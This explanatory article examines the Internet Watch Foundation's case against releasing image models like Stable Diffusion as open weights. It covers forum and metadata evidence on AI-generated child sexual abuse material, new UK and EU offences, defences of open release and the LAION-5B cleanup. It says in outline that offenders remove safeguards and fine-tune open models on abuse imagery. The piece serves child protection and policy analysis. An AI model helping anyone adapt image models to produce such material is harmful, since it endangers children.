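# The Internet Watch Foundation's position on open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion

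## What the Internet Watch Foundation found about the models offenders use

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and works to get it removed. In 2023 it began to receive reports of CSAM made with artificial intelligence, or "AI CSAM". Since then it has maintained that the people who make this material mostly use open-weight image models, which anyone can download, run on a private computer and alter. The leading early example was Stable Diffusion, released by the London company Stability AI in August 2022. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, so the IWF wants regulators to examine such models before release. Defenders of open release dispute how much that would help. Much of the argument depends on which models offenders use, and the evidence for the IWF's claim is narrower than its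 confident wording implies.

### The charity and what it can see

Technology companies, government, global funders and the public pay for the IWF's work, according to its first report on the subject, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). By July 2024 Stability AI, whose releases are part of the dispute, had joined as the IWF's first member from the AI sector, as the charity noted in its second report, *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024).

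The IWF's hotline works from public tips and its own searches. British law makes it a crime for most people to possess this imagery, but the IWF has legal permission to view, assess and keep it, as it explains in its third report, *Harm without limits* (2026). Its analysts can therefore examine images that few outsiders can. Because academics cannot simply regrade a sample of the images, readers have to accept the IWF's classifications largely on trust.

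The IWF's knowledge of offenders' software comes mainly from what they post where its analysts can read it. The IWF investigates publicly accessible parts of the ordinary web and the dark web, which people reach through software that hides who they are. It does not enter peer-to-peer networks or encrypted chats, it cannot buy material from behind a paywall, and in 2023 it had no remit to test the models that offenders shared. Police forces cover the closed areas and share some intelligence. The IWF accepts that it cannot see a substantial proportion of AI CSAM, including models that people keep on offline devices.

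### Downloadable and hosted image models

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. Developers train it on huge numbers of captioned images, mostly gathered from the internet. The leading systems of 2023 were diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to images and the model learns to remove it step by step. The trained model can then start from random noise and produce a new picture. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts.

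A company that offers a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send requests over the internet, and the company can refuse or record a request, or close the user's account. OpenAI's DALL-E and Midjourney worked this way in 2023, when the IWF judged their controls highly effective against CSAM. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so users can run it on their own computers without any company seeing their requests. The IWF calls these models "open-source" and defines the term by the release of source code, but the weights are what let users run a model without its developer.

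Open-weight models and hosted services can overlap, because a website may run somebody else's open-weight model on its own servers and sell access to the results. The IWF observed that sites offering AI pornography usually have a ready-made general model built in. If that model is open-weight, an image from such a site comes from both an open-weight model and a hosted service, which makes it harder to count "open" against "closed".

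Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of images. Artists do it to capture a style, and companies do it to depict their own products. It can produce a complete new version of the model or a small add-on file that changes the output without altering the original weights. Fine-tuning is a problem for child protection because it can undo a developer's decision about what to exclude. A developer can keep pornography out of the training data, as Stability AI did from version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, but once the weights are public, other people can train the model on whatever images they like.

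Offenders do this with abuse imagery, including images of victims the IWF's analysts recognise. On one forum in 2023, the IWF found just over 100 posts in which users claimed to share such models. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 individual models available on a dark web forum, including some that reproduce the likenesses of identified victims and of child actors.

Stable Diffusion mattered in 2022 and 2023 because it was the only one of the three leading text-to-image models listed in the IWF's first report that people could download. Image quality had improved sharply during 2022, and by the autumn of 2023 the IWF's analysts found some AI images indistinguishable from photographs. Stability AI had given the public a model close to the best available, and a large, mostly law-abiding community of hobbyists and developers grew up around open models, sharing fine-tuned versions and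 advice.

### Two counts on one forum

The IWF says it handled 375 reports containing AI-generated content between April 2023 and March 2024, of which only 70 contained criminal AI CSAM. Because reports from the public provided so little material, the charity collected the AI-generated images that users posted over a month on one dark web forum devoted to CSAM, and had twelve analysts assess them against British law. It repeated the study six months later.

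The test came from two statutes. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs however they were made. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers prohibited images of children that do not look like photographs, such as drawings and cartoons.

| | September 2023 | 9 March to 7 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
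| AI images posted, duplicates included | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108 | 12,148 |
| How the IWF chose them | Those most likely to be criminal | Every unique image |
| Criminal pseudo-photographs | 2,562 | 2,985 |
| Criminal non-photographic images | 416 | 527 |
| All criminal images | 2,978 | 3,512 |
| Criminal share of those assessed | 27% | 29% |
| Analysts' time | 87.5 hours | 130.5 hours |

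The two similar percentages in the table are not comparable because the IWF selected images for assessment differently each year. In 2023 it set aside 9,146 images before the assessment because they showed no children or were clearly lawful. In 2024 it assessed every image left after removing duplicates. As a share of all images posted, criminal images rose from about 15% to about 25%. Users posted roughly a third fewer AI images in the second month, but the number of criminal ones rose by 18%.

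The images also became more realistic. In 2023, 82% of those assessed looked enough like photographs for the stricter law to apply if their content was criminal; in 2024, 90% did. The share of criminal pseudo-photographs in the most severe legal category rose from 22% to 32%. The IWF took this as a sign that the technology and its users were both improving. That is plausible, but a change in who was posting could also explain it. A few regular posters supplied large batches of the images in both months, and the IWF says this group had partly changed in between. New posters with different habits could have shifted all of these percentages. The forum's users also preferred certain kinds of imagery, so the proportions may not hold for other forums.

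Neither count shows which models the offenders used, because analysts graded what each picture depicted and whether it could pass for a photograph, not which software made it. The IWF based its 2023 statement that offenders "overwhelmingly favoured" open-source technology on forum conversations. Its analysts had read users recommending one open-source tool to each other, complaining that online services blocked their requests, and warning that those services posed a security risk. This is decent evidence of its kind, since people swapping practical advice have little reason to invent it. But the IWF did not count how many users held each view, and people who post advice on software may differ from people who only use it.

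### The metadata

For the 2024 study, the IWF looked for more direct evidence in metadata, the record an image file can carry of how someone made it. With help from the firm Camera Forensics, the charity extracted whatever metadata survived in the 12,148 unique images. This remains the only count the IWF has published of the models used to make a set of images.

Useful metadata survived in 1,675 files, or 14%. In 1,290 of these, it identified the main model that produced the image, which could be a base model as its developer released it or a version that a user had fine-tuned. At least 897 of the 1,290 images, or 70%, came from a main model that anyone could download from a public site. The IWF concluded that the rest, "up to 30%", may have come from models fine-tuned on CSAM. The split was roughly the same among the criminal images whose main model was identified.

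The 70% figure is solid evidence that people on this forum were making images, including criminal ones, with publicly available models. It does not measure any developer's market share. "Publicly available" covers both base models and fine-tuned derivatives that third parties had made and uploaded, often for generating adult pornography. The IWF did not publish the split between the two. That split matters a good deal for policy because a developer controls what goes into a base model, but only the hosting site can take down a third party's derivative.

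The 30% is an upper limit on the share of images made with main models trained on abuse imagery. It counts every image that the IWF could not match to a public model, and some of those models may have been private without being trained on such imagery. The figure also covers only main models. Offenders can combine a public main model with an add-on file, and the IWF found that more of the add-ons recorded in the set appeared to have been trained on abuse imagery, including many for generating images of named children. An image among the 897 could therefore be criminal because of such an add-on, so the 70% and 30% figures do not separate harmless models from abusive ones.

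The IWF reports that 86% of the images had no useful metadata, which it attributes to offenders routinely removing it from images they make with open-source models. People who remove metadata tend to do so for whole batches, so the files that kept it probably came from the same few sets and the same few people. The 1,290 images therefore represent far fewer than 1,290 separate choices of model. They might reflect the habits of a very small group, whose size the IWF did not estimate. The files without metadata don't show which models were used, because anyone can strip metadata from any image, whatever its source. The 897 images make up about 7% of everything assessed.

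The 2024 report gives one other figure about models, which covers files offered rather than images made. Of the apparently CSAM-trained models that forum users linked to directly, 35% were for a newer base model and the rest were for older versions. The IWF withheld the models' names. Based on this figure and some users' own statements, it saw a gradual move towards more recent releases.

The metadata analysis does not compare open-weight models with hosted ones. The IWF published no figure for images from hosted services, so the 70% does not show what proportion of offenders prefer downloadable software.

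### What the IWF named and what others named

The IWF's public wording about Stable Diffusion is guarded. The IWF calls it the leading open-source text-to-image model, discusses Stability AI's terms of use, and states that the company cannot in practice prevent its models from producing images that those terms forbid. However, the IWF mostly redacts the names of the software that offenders choose, both in its own text and in the forum posts it reproduces, to keep the public version of its report from resembling a guide. Its published finding is therefore about a class of models rather than a particular one.

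The IWF's redacted passages do not identify the model, but other sources name Stable Diffusion. In June 2023 the BBC reported that makers of AI abuse images were using it, and in the same month researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, discussed it by name in a paper on the problem. These are the sources to cite for a claim about Stable Diffusion specifically.

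### The record since 2024

The IWF called open-source models offenders' "tool of choice" in July 2024 and again in March 2026. Both times, it said this was because the models run on the user's own device, accept any request, and lack meaningful moderation or detection. Its analysts have also seen offenders advise one another against hosted services for fear of surveillance, and some forums ban users who try these services. The IWF also estimated that open-source models are several months behind commercial hosted systems and that the gap is narrowing.

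The new evidence again comes from observing forums and does not include a count of models. The IWF describes these forum users as a community that puts anonymity and control first, and people with those priorities are the most likely to want software that runs offline. Someone who makes an image with a phone app and sends it to a classmate may never visit such a forum, so the forum evidence provides little information about that person's tools.

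The IWF counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its release *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. An earlier IWF release from January, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), had put the number of videos at 3,440. The other 4,586 were still images, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images of all kinds that the IWF recorded that year, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

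Video accounts for all of that growth. If 8,029 is 14% above the 2024 total, then the 2024 total was around 7,000, nearly all of it still images, and the number of stills fell by about a third in 2025. It has since risen again. The IWF assessed 6,310 criminal AI-generated images in the first six months of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 figure as 4,512, slightly below the 4,586 stills in the annual data. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), relaying a report in the Guardian, says the new count covers still images only, so it should be compared with the 2025 figure for stills, not with the 8,029 total that includes video.

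None of these totals shows which models made the images. The IWF breaks down its 2025 image figures by severity, sex and age but not by software, and the same rise could have come from downloadable models, hosted services or both. The totals also depend on where analysts search. In 2023 the IWF acknowledged that it could raise its AI figures by searching more for AI material, but that this would leave less time to search places where it knew it would find photographs of real abuse.

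## The Foundation's argument about release and what it asks for

The IWF's case for earlier regulation depends on how much control a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. The argument does not require an exact count of the offenders who use downloadable models, which the IWF's figures do not provide.

A downloaded model works offline, so no company can filter requests or detect abuse as it could on its own servers. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards or train the model further. If the developer later learns of misuse, it can publish a safer version, but it cannot recall copies of the old one. The IWF concludes that developers have to protect against misuse before they release a model, while they still control every copy.

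The IWF took this argument to Parliament in *King's Speech Debate 15 November 2023* (2023), a briefing for the debate on the government's planned laws. It explained that because Stable Diffusion is open-source, people can run it on their own machines with no limits on what they request. It also wrote that "all or almost all" of the AI CSAM it had found came from Stable Diffusion, which is far more specific than its redacted research reports. The IWF gave no count to support this statement, and its later metadata analysis named no models, so the statement is good evidence of what the IWF's analysts believed in 2023 but not a measurement.

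The claim that published weights cannot be recalled is hard to dispute. It is harder to argue from this for regulation before release, because users who can remove a developer's safeguard can also remove one that a regulator required. Rules on new releases would also not affect models already in circulation. Such rules could still influence what a developer trains its model on and how much work an offender has to do to adapt it, or stop a release altogether.

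### Whether the IWF wants to stop open release

The IWF has not asked governments to forbid open release. In its 2023 report, it wrote that the debate between open and closed models had "no simple solution" and that both approaches carried risks and benefits. The parliamentary briefing a month later recommended working with academic and open-source communities to keep the technology safe.

The IWF has since hardened its language. In March 2026 it called for a comprehensive EU ban, with no exceptions, on AI CSAM "and the tools used to create it". *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), the statement that made this call, says the ban should include the material itself, instructions for making it, and models fine-tuned to generate it. The statement does not list general-purpose base models such as Stable Diffusion, though the quoted phrase alone could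 cover Stable Diffusion because offenders have used it.

### Requests since 2023

| Date | Asked of | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK government | Oversight of models and datasets before anyone sells them or makes them open-source |
| 2023 | UK government | A ban on guides to making AI CSAM |
| 2023–24 | Search engines | Remove fine-tuned derivatives linked to abuse from search results |
| 2023–24 | Developers | Clear terms of use |
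| 2024 | UK government | Criminal offences for models built for abuse, as well as for guides |
| March 2026 | UK government | An AI Bill that makes testing before release mandatory |
| March 2026 | Developers | Built-in protections, strong moderation and training data screened for known CSAM |
| March 2026 | EU lawmakers | A ban on AI CSAM, guides and models fine-tuned to produce it |

*AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), a blog post, sets out the IWF's March 2026 requests to the UK government and to developers, and proposes putting all of them into the AI Bill. The request about training data is the most concrete. The IWF keeps a hash list, a set of digital fingerprints of more than three million confirmed abuse images. A developer can compute the same kind of fingerprint for each image it plans to train on and discard any that match. This keeps known abuse images out of a base model,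 but it cannot find unconfirmed ones or affect what other people add to the model later.

Terms of use and search results offer less control over an open-weight model. Terms may give a company grounds to act against a customer it can identify, but they do not restrain an anonymous person working offline. Removing a derivative model from search results makes it harder for newcomers to find, but makes little difference to someone who gets a direct link from a forum, as users of the forum the IWF studied could.

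The IWF asked nothing by name of the sites that host models in either its 2023 parliamentary briefing or its March 2026 list for the AI Bill, and it addressed its request for content moderation to developers. In its 2023 report, the IWF doubted that anyone had the legal power to demand that a site remove a derivative, which may be why it turned to search engines instead. The omission matters because most of the forum images with an identifiable main model came from models on public sites, and those sites can take down derivatives that the original developer cannot.

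The IWF presents its call for regulation as popular. In its March 2026 release on the UK, it cited a poll in which 82% of adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The polling company Savanta surveyed 2,204 people online and weighted the results to represent the country. The poll shows broad support for safety by design, but respondents may not have considered whether developers should still be free to publish weights, which is the point in dispute.

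The IWF also continues to ask companies to act without waiting for a law. In mid-2026 it called on them to evaluate and safeguard models before release, according to the Essex Safeguarding Children Board's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026).

### What "cannot be adapted" would require

The first item on the IWF's list for an AI Bill is that developers test systems before release to ensure they "cannot be adapted" to generate CSAM. This standard is demanding but understandable for a hosted model, because the company decides whether customers may fine-tune the model, can inspect the images they upload for that purpose, and can fix weaknesses it discovers later.

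The developer of an open-weight model has none of these powers after release. Read literally, the wording would require that developer to show that nobody could ever make CSAM with the model, no matter what images they trained it on or what add-on files they attached. Tests can't show this, because testers can find adaptation methods that work but can't rule out the ones they haven't tried. Offenders have already trained existing open models on abuse imagery, so it is hard to see how a capable image model with published weights could pass. The requirement would then amount to a ban on open release, which the IWF has not requested.

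The rest of the list suggests a weaker meaning. The IWF also wants built-in protections that make abuse "technically more difficult", which it would not need if every approved model were already impossible to adapt. On this reading, testers might spend a fixed amount of time and money trying to adapt a model, and the developer would have to show that it resisted these attempts reasonably well. But in that list the IWF does not propose a pass mark, or explain who would judge the result and what would happen to a model that failed.

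It is also unclear whether giving weights away counts as "release to market", the phrase the IWF used in 2026. Its 2023 request expressly covered technologies "made open-source or available to markets". The IWF presumably still means both, since so much of its evidence concerns free models, but a bill would have to cover both explicitly.

### The image-generator offence

The IWF has had more success with its request for criminal offences. In 2023 it hoped to amend the government's Criminal Justice Bill to ban guides, but the bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. The next government included offences covering both guides and purpose-built models in what became the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

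The Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which is a "thing" made or adapted for creating CSA images or helping to create them. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition can cover a complete fine-tuned model, a small add-on file or a website that sells access to either. "CSA images" are images that the 1978 and 2009 statutes already cover, including non-photographic ones. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine or both. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director or manager, that person is guilty too.

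A person charged with possession has a defence if they received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. People charged with possession or supply also have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the generator was. Further defences cover the intelligence services, Ofcom (the UK's online safety regulator), and work to prevent or investigate crime.

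For open-weight developers, the important words are "made or adapted for use", because a general-purpose model may be able to produce CSAM without anyone having made it for that purpose. In a factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the UK government promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and says it targets offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. The section creating the offence does not exempt developers as such, and one who built a model for abuse would be guilty. Developers' protection therefore depends on the purpose requirement and the defences.

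Parliament took a different approach to tools that create fake intimate images of adults. Under another section of the Act, the test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the maker or supplier provided the tool for that use. The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to stop people using it to make such images without consent. That gives suppliers who might fall within the offence a direct incentive to build in safeguards. The CSA image-generator offence has no equivalent defence and gives the developer of a general-purpose model little new reason to change its design.

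The offence could do more to change how hosting sites behave. A site that stores a user's file is exempt if it did not know that the file was a CSA image-generator and if it promptly removes the file or blocks access once it does know. The IWF would still have no power to order a removal, but a well-evidenced notice from its analysts could give a site that knowledge, and the site would then risk prosecution if it left the file up. This partly answers the IWF's doubt from 2023. The offence may not help much with foreign sites, because the Act applies it abroad mainly to UK nationals and bodies formed under UK law.

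The Act also widens the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to cover guides to creating CSA images, and creates a matching offence in Scotland. The old law covered advice on abusing children but excluded pseudo-photographs, a gap the IWF pointed out to Parliament in 2023.

None of these offences took effect when the Bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Under the Act, the Secretary of State decides when the image-generator offence begins in England and Wales, and the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice decide for their own jurisdictions. In July, the law firm DWF told police forces in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that only part of the Act was in force and that ministers would probably bring in the rest in stages. On 25 August, the official text still listed the image-generator and manual provisions as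 not yet in force.

### Permission to test

Testing whether a model can produce CSAM creates an illegal image if the model fails the test. Companies were therefore legally blocked from such testing or faced significant legal risk, as the UK government explained in its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. As a result, developers could not check directly whether their safeguards worked.

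On 12 November 2025 the government proposed to let ministers authorise testers. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), named AI developers and the IWF as possible testers. The government supported the proposal with IWF figures showing that reports of AI CSAM more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report in this count is a webpage, which may contain many images. The number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560 over the same period, although more of them were in the most severe legal category.

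The final Act allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences, including making indecent images of children and possessing a CSA image-generator. Testers could investigate whether someone had made or adapted a technology to produce illegal material. This would help to provide evidence that the IWF lacked in 2023, when it had no remit to test the models that offenders shared. Testers could also examine whether an ordinary model can produce such material, before or after its release. Ministers may attach conditions, charge fees and make it a crime to break the rules.

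The power to make these regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations, and the Secretary of State then has to authorise the testers.

The testing provisions do not require developers to test a model, give testers access before release, or withhold a model that fails. Once an open-weight model is public, an authorised tester can download it without the developer's help, but by then it is too late to prevent copying. Testing before release depends on the developer's cooperation, and developers who are less concerned about abuse are less likely to cooperate.

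The IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, welcomed the plan in November 2025, saying it "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, also welcomed it but said that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. In March 2026, the IWF likewise wrote that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them".

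### The European Union

The EU has been revising its directive on child sexual abuse, which sets minimum standards for member states' criminal laws. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a political agreement on 22 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on criminal law rules* (2026). The new offences cover AI-generated abuse material, instruction manuals, and AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" for abuse, according to a summary in CDE Almería's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*.

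The IWF welcomed the deal the next day in *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026), noting that it would criminalise the design, adaptation, distribution and supply of such systems. *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (AFP, 2026) reported that designers of AI systems that create these images could face jail. The word "specifically" points to the same narrower target as the British offence, although AFP's summary could seem to threaten anyone whose model can produce CSAM.

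The political agreement can become criminal law only after Parliament and the Council formally adopt the directive and member states then change their own laws. On the day of the agreement, ECLAG (2026), a coalition that campaigns for EU laws against child sexual abuse, was still waiting for the final text.

A separate change to the EU's AI Act comes closer to the IWF's demand for safety before release. *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that in May 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to ban companies from placing AI systems on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to stop the systems from generating CSAM. The deal gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. An open-weight developer could plausibly take reasonable measures, even though it could not prove that nobody will ever adapt its model. But the provision applies to AI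 systems, and the AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside them, so it may burden companies that build products from open weights more than a developer that only publishes the weights.

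## The case for open release and what developers and hosts have done

Defenders of open release generally accept that nobody can recall a published model. They argue that published weights bring benefits that hosted models cannot. They also argue that governments should punish people who abuse a general-purpose model or build tools for abuse, but leave the model available to everyone else. Stability AI made much of this case to Parliament in September 2023, two months before the IWF sent its own briefing.

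### The benefits of published weights

Ben Brooks, then Stability AI's head of public policy, defended open models largely on competition grounds in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 12 September 2023). He put the cost of training GPT-4, then one of the leading closed models, at about $100 million. Few companies can afford that, but a small firm can adapt a published model that another company has trained. Without open models, Brooks feared, AI would repeat the pattern of a digital economy with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers".

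Brooks also raised privacy. An organisation that uses a hosted model sends its data to another company, perhaps abroad, while one that runs open weights can keep that data in-house. He was thinking of hospitals and public agencies, but a design studio working on an unreleased product has similar reasons to run an image model on its own machines.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest academic case for open release. Its 25 authors include university researchers and staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which publish, host or promote open models. They point out that the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may do, whereas people with the weights can set their own limits. An artist might want this freedom to make lawful work that a hosted service refuses to produce.

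Open release also helps scientists. Some safety and security research requires direct access to the weights, and companies regularly retire hosted models, which prevents others from repeating earlier experiments. Kapoor and colleagues add that weights alone are not enough for much of this work. Tracing a model's biases to their origin, for example, also requires the training data, which most open-weight developers do not publish.

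Witnesses to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee disagreed about how much outside scrutiny of open models achieves. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 8 November, Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai said that open models let many people find and fix problems, and that "security through secrecy and obscurity is not the way forward". Adriano Koshiyama, whose company Holistic AI audits AI systems, countered that academics had repeatedly found racial and other biases in open facial recognition models, yet nobody had fixed the models and people were still using them. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models, noted that researchers had far fewer tests for image models than for language models.

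Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, accepted that closed models were opaque and could entrench large companies. But he told the Lords committee that open release is also a business strategy and "not altruistic", and that malicious users had already adapted open image models to produce CSAM. According to Computer Weekly's summary, the committee's final report said that open models widen access and increase competition, but raised concerns about control and recommended that the government assess the benefits and risks closely.

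Brooks told Hogarth that "you can have open and safe". He divided the risks of AI into three groups. He wanted regulators to set performance standards for AI in sensitive settings such as healthcare. He said developers of the most powerful models might have to pass an evaluation for dangerous new abilities before release. The third group was intentional misuse, including the deliberate production of unsafe content, which he wanted developers, app makers and online platforms to reduce through many partial safeguards. The IWF's request for mandatory testing would, in effect, treat image abuse in the way Brooks reserved for dangerous new abilities.

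### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argued that assessments of open release should consider its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. Their framework has six steps: identifying the threat, describing the harm that exists without open models, describing existing defences, giving evidence of added harm, considering how hard that harm would be to defend against, and stating the remaining assumptions and uncertainties.

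Six of the seven studies assessed with this framework, each about a different kind of misuse, were judged incomplete. The exception was the June 2023 paper on CSAM by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn. As a baseline, it reported that less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums studied was photorealistic and computer-generated. It also had evidence that most computer-generated CSAM came from Stable Diffusion models, whose users had disabled the watermarking. The added harms included new images of past victims and a heavier workload for police trying to find children in danger. A complete analysis can still find a small risk, so the score does not measure how much harm open release caused.

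The finding about Stable Diffusion may also reflect the model's general popularity. Brooks told the Lords that, by some estimates, Stable Diffusion produced about 80% of all AI-generated images. If so, it would have produced most AI CSAM even if offenders had chosen their software the same way as everyone else. The forum posts in which users explained why they avoided hosted services are better evidence that openness itself attracted them.

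Kapoor and colleagues worked through all six steps for sexual imagery of adults made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop and face-swapping tools, but open models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and non-experts could easily use the fine-tuned model once somebody had shared it. Developers of closed models could enforce safeguards that users of open models could bypass. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" and that defences "seem hard". This is a substantial concession from people who favour openness, and most of the reasoning applies equally to CSAM.

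They nevertheless reached a different policy conclusion from the IWF's. Many image models can run on a phone or laptop, so they thought it generally infeasible to stop such models from spreading. They considered it "feasible and warranted" to crack down on models tailored for abuse, which is roughly what the UK's image-generator offence does. Their feasibility argument is strong for models already in circulation but weaker for an unreleased model, because the developer can still keep the weights private.

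The choice of baseline matters more now than it did in 2022. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Columbia University, gives two possible baselines, closed models and pre-existing technologies. The first version of Stable Diffusion added a great deal to what people could do with photo-editing software. Pre-existing technologies now include many open image models, so a new one may add little even if it can produce the same abuse. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single developer appearing responsible.

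Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their framework as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. It does not include a way to weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk, so two people could agree on every step and still disagree about whether to release it.

### What Stability AI and Black Forest Labs did

Stability AI mainly safeguards its open models by filtering their training data, and it has filtered out pornography since Stable Diffusion 2.0. A model trained on less sexual material should be worse at producing it. In December 2023 the company said that it hosted only filtered versions, according to *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023). It also said it had not released the unfiltered 2022 version that Stanford's researchers described as the most popular model for explicit images. "We can't take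 that back," Lloyd Richardson said of that version. He works for the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Canada's hotline for reporting online child sexual exploitation.

Stability AI gained access to the IWF's hash list when it joined the charity in July 2024 (IWF, 2024). According to the IWF's *Generative AI Model Providers*, developers can use the list to screen training data and to block known abuse images when users upload them. Blocking uploads works only on a hosted service.

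Stability AI published the following results for April 2024 to April 2025. NCMEC is the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation.

| Safeguard | Published result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for CSAM | 100% tested, 0% with problems | Testers used requests for adult sexual images as a substitute |
| Screening training data | No CSAM detected | The company ran the IWF's and Thorn's hash lists on only a subset of the data |
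| Reports to NCMEC | 13 | The company detected this material through its hosted service |
| Labelling images as AI-generated | Labels on images from the hosted service | No labels from openly released models |

The company used a substitute test partly because of the legal barrier to direct testing. A British law enforcement unit also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before release and could not get it to generate CSAM. This is more direct evidence than the company's own tests, and it suggests that the released model was reasonably resistant to ordinary requests. Neither result shows how the model would behave after further training.

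Black Forest Labs, another developer of text-to-image models, joined the IWF in March 2025. The IWF (2025) said membership would give the company access to its hash list, which then held more than 2.7 million fingerprints. Black Forest Labs' chief executive, Robin Rombach, said the company was committed to preventing misuse. The announcement contained no test results and did not specify whether the company would use the list to screen training data, uploads or both.

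### The LAION-5B dataset

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it partly on LAION-5B, a dataset of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. The non-profit LAION published the dataset without storing the images. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, told O'Brien and Hadero that he wanted to stop a handful of powerful companies from controlling the future of AI.

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known CSAM images in the dataset. David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with those of known abuse images, then used software that finds similar images to look for more candidates. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*,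 the researchers did not view the material, and the Canadian Centre confirmed matches where possible. Press reports gave a total of more than 3,200 suspected images. LAION later cited a narrower figure from the same study, 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely CSAM.

Those links made up about 0.00002% of the dataset. Stanford's researchers thought the linked images had probably still influenced what models could produce, partly because some victims appeared repeatedly. But a model may also produce abuse imagery by combining what it has learned from lawful images, so removing every illegal image would not make the model safe.

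The discovery is probably the best example of outside scrutiny in this debate. Thiel could search the dataset because LAION had published it, whereas outsiders cannot search a closed developer's data. But LAION had compiled the dataset in the summer of 2022, and people had been downloading Stable Diffusion for more than a year by the time Thiel published his findings. Google, by contrast, built its Imagen model on a LAION dataset but decided in 2022 not to make the model public after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data.

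LAION (2023) took its datasets down on 19 December, the day before Stanford released its report, and said it was already working with the IWF to find illegal content. In August 2024, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with lists from the IWF, the Canadian Centre and Thiel. The three lists overlapped, and their contributions were very uneven:

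| Source | Fingerprints supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The IWF's list accounted for fewer than 1% of the links that LAION removed. LAION used exact matching, which misses even slightly altered copies, for both the IWF's list and the Canadian one. The Canadian list was about six times as long but produced about sixty times as many matches. On this evidence, developers who screen training data with the IWF's list should also use other organisations' lists.

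LAION described 2,236 as an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, but it is an upper limit only for material that child protection groups already knew about. LAION concluded that its earlier automatic filters had not been reliable enough on their own. It urged laboratories to replace their old copies of the dataset, but cleaning the data does not change models that developers have already trained on the old version.

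### Hosting sites and the Thorn principles

Stanford's researchers also wanted websites, "where feasible", to stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). By September 2024 Runway, which had partnered with Stability AI, had removed an early version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, though this did not affect existing copies.

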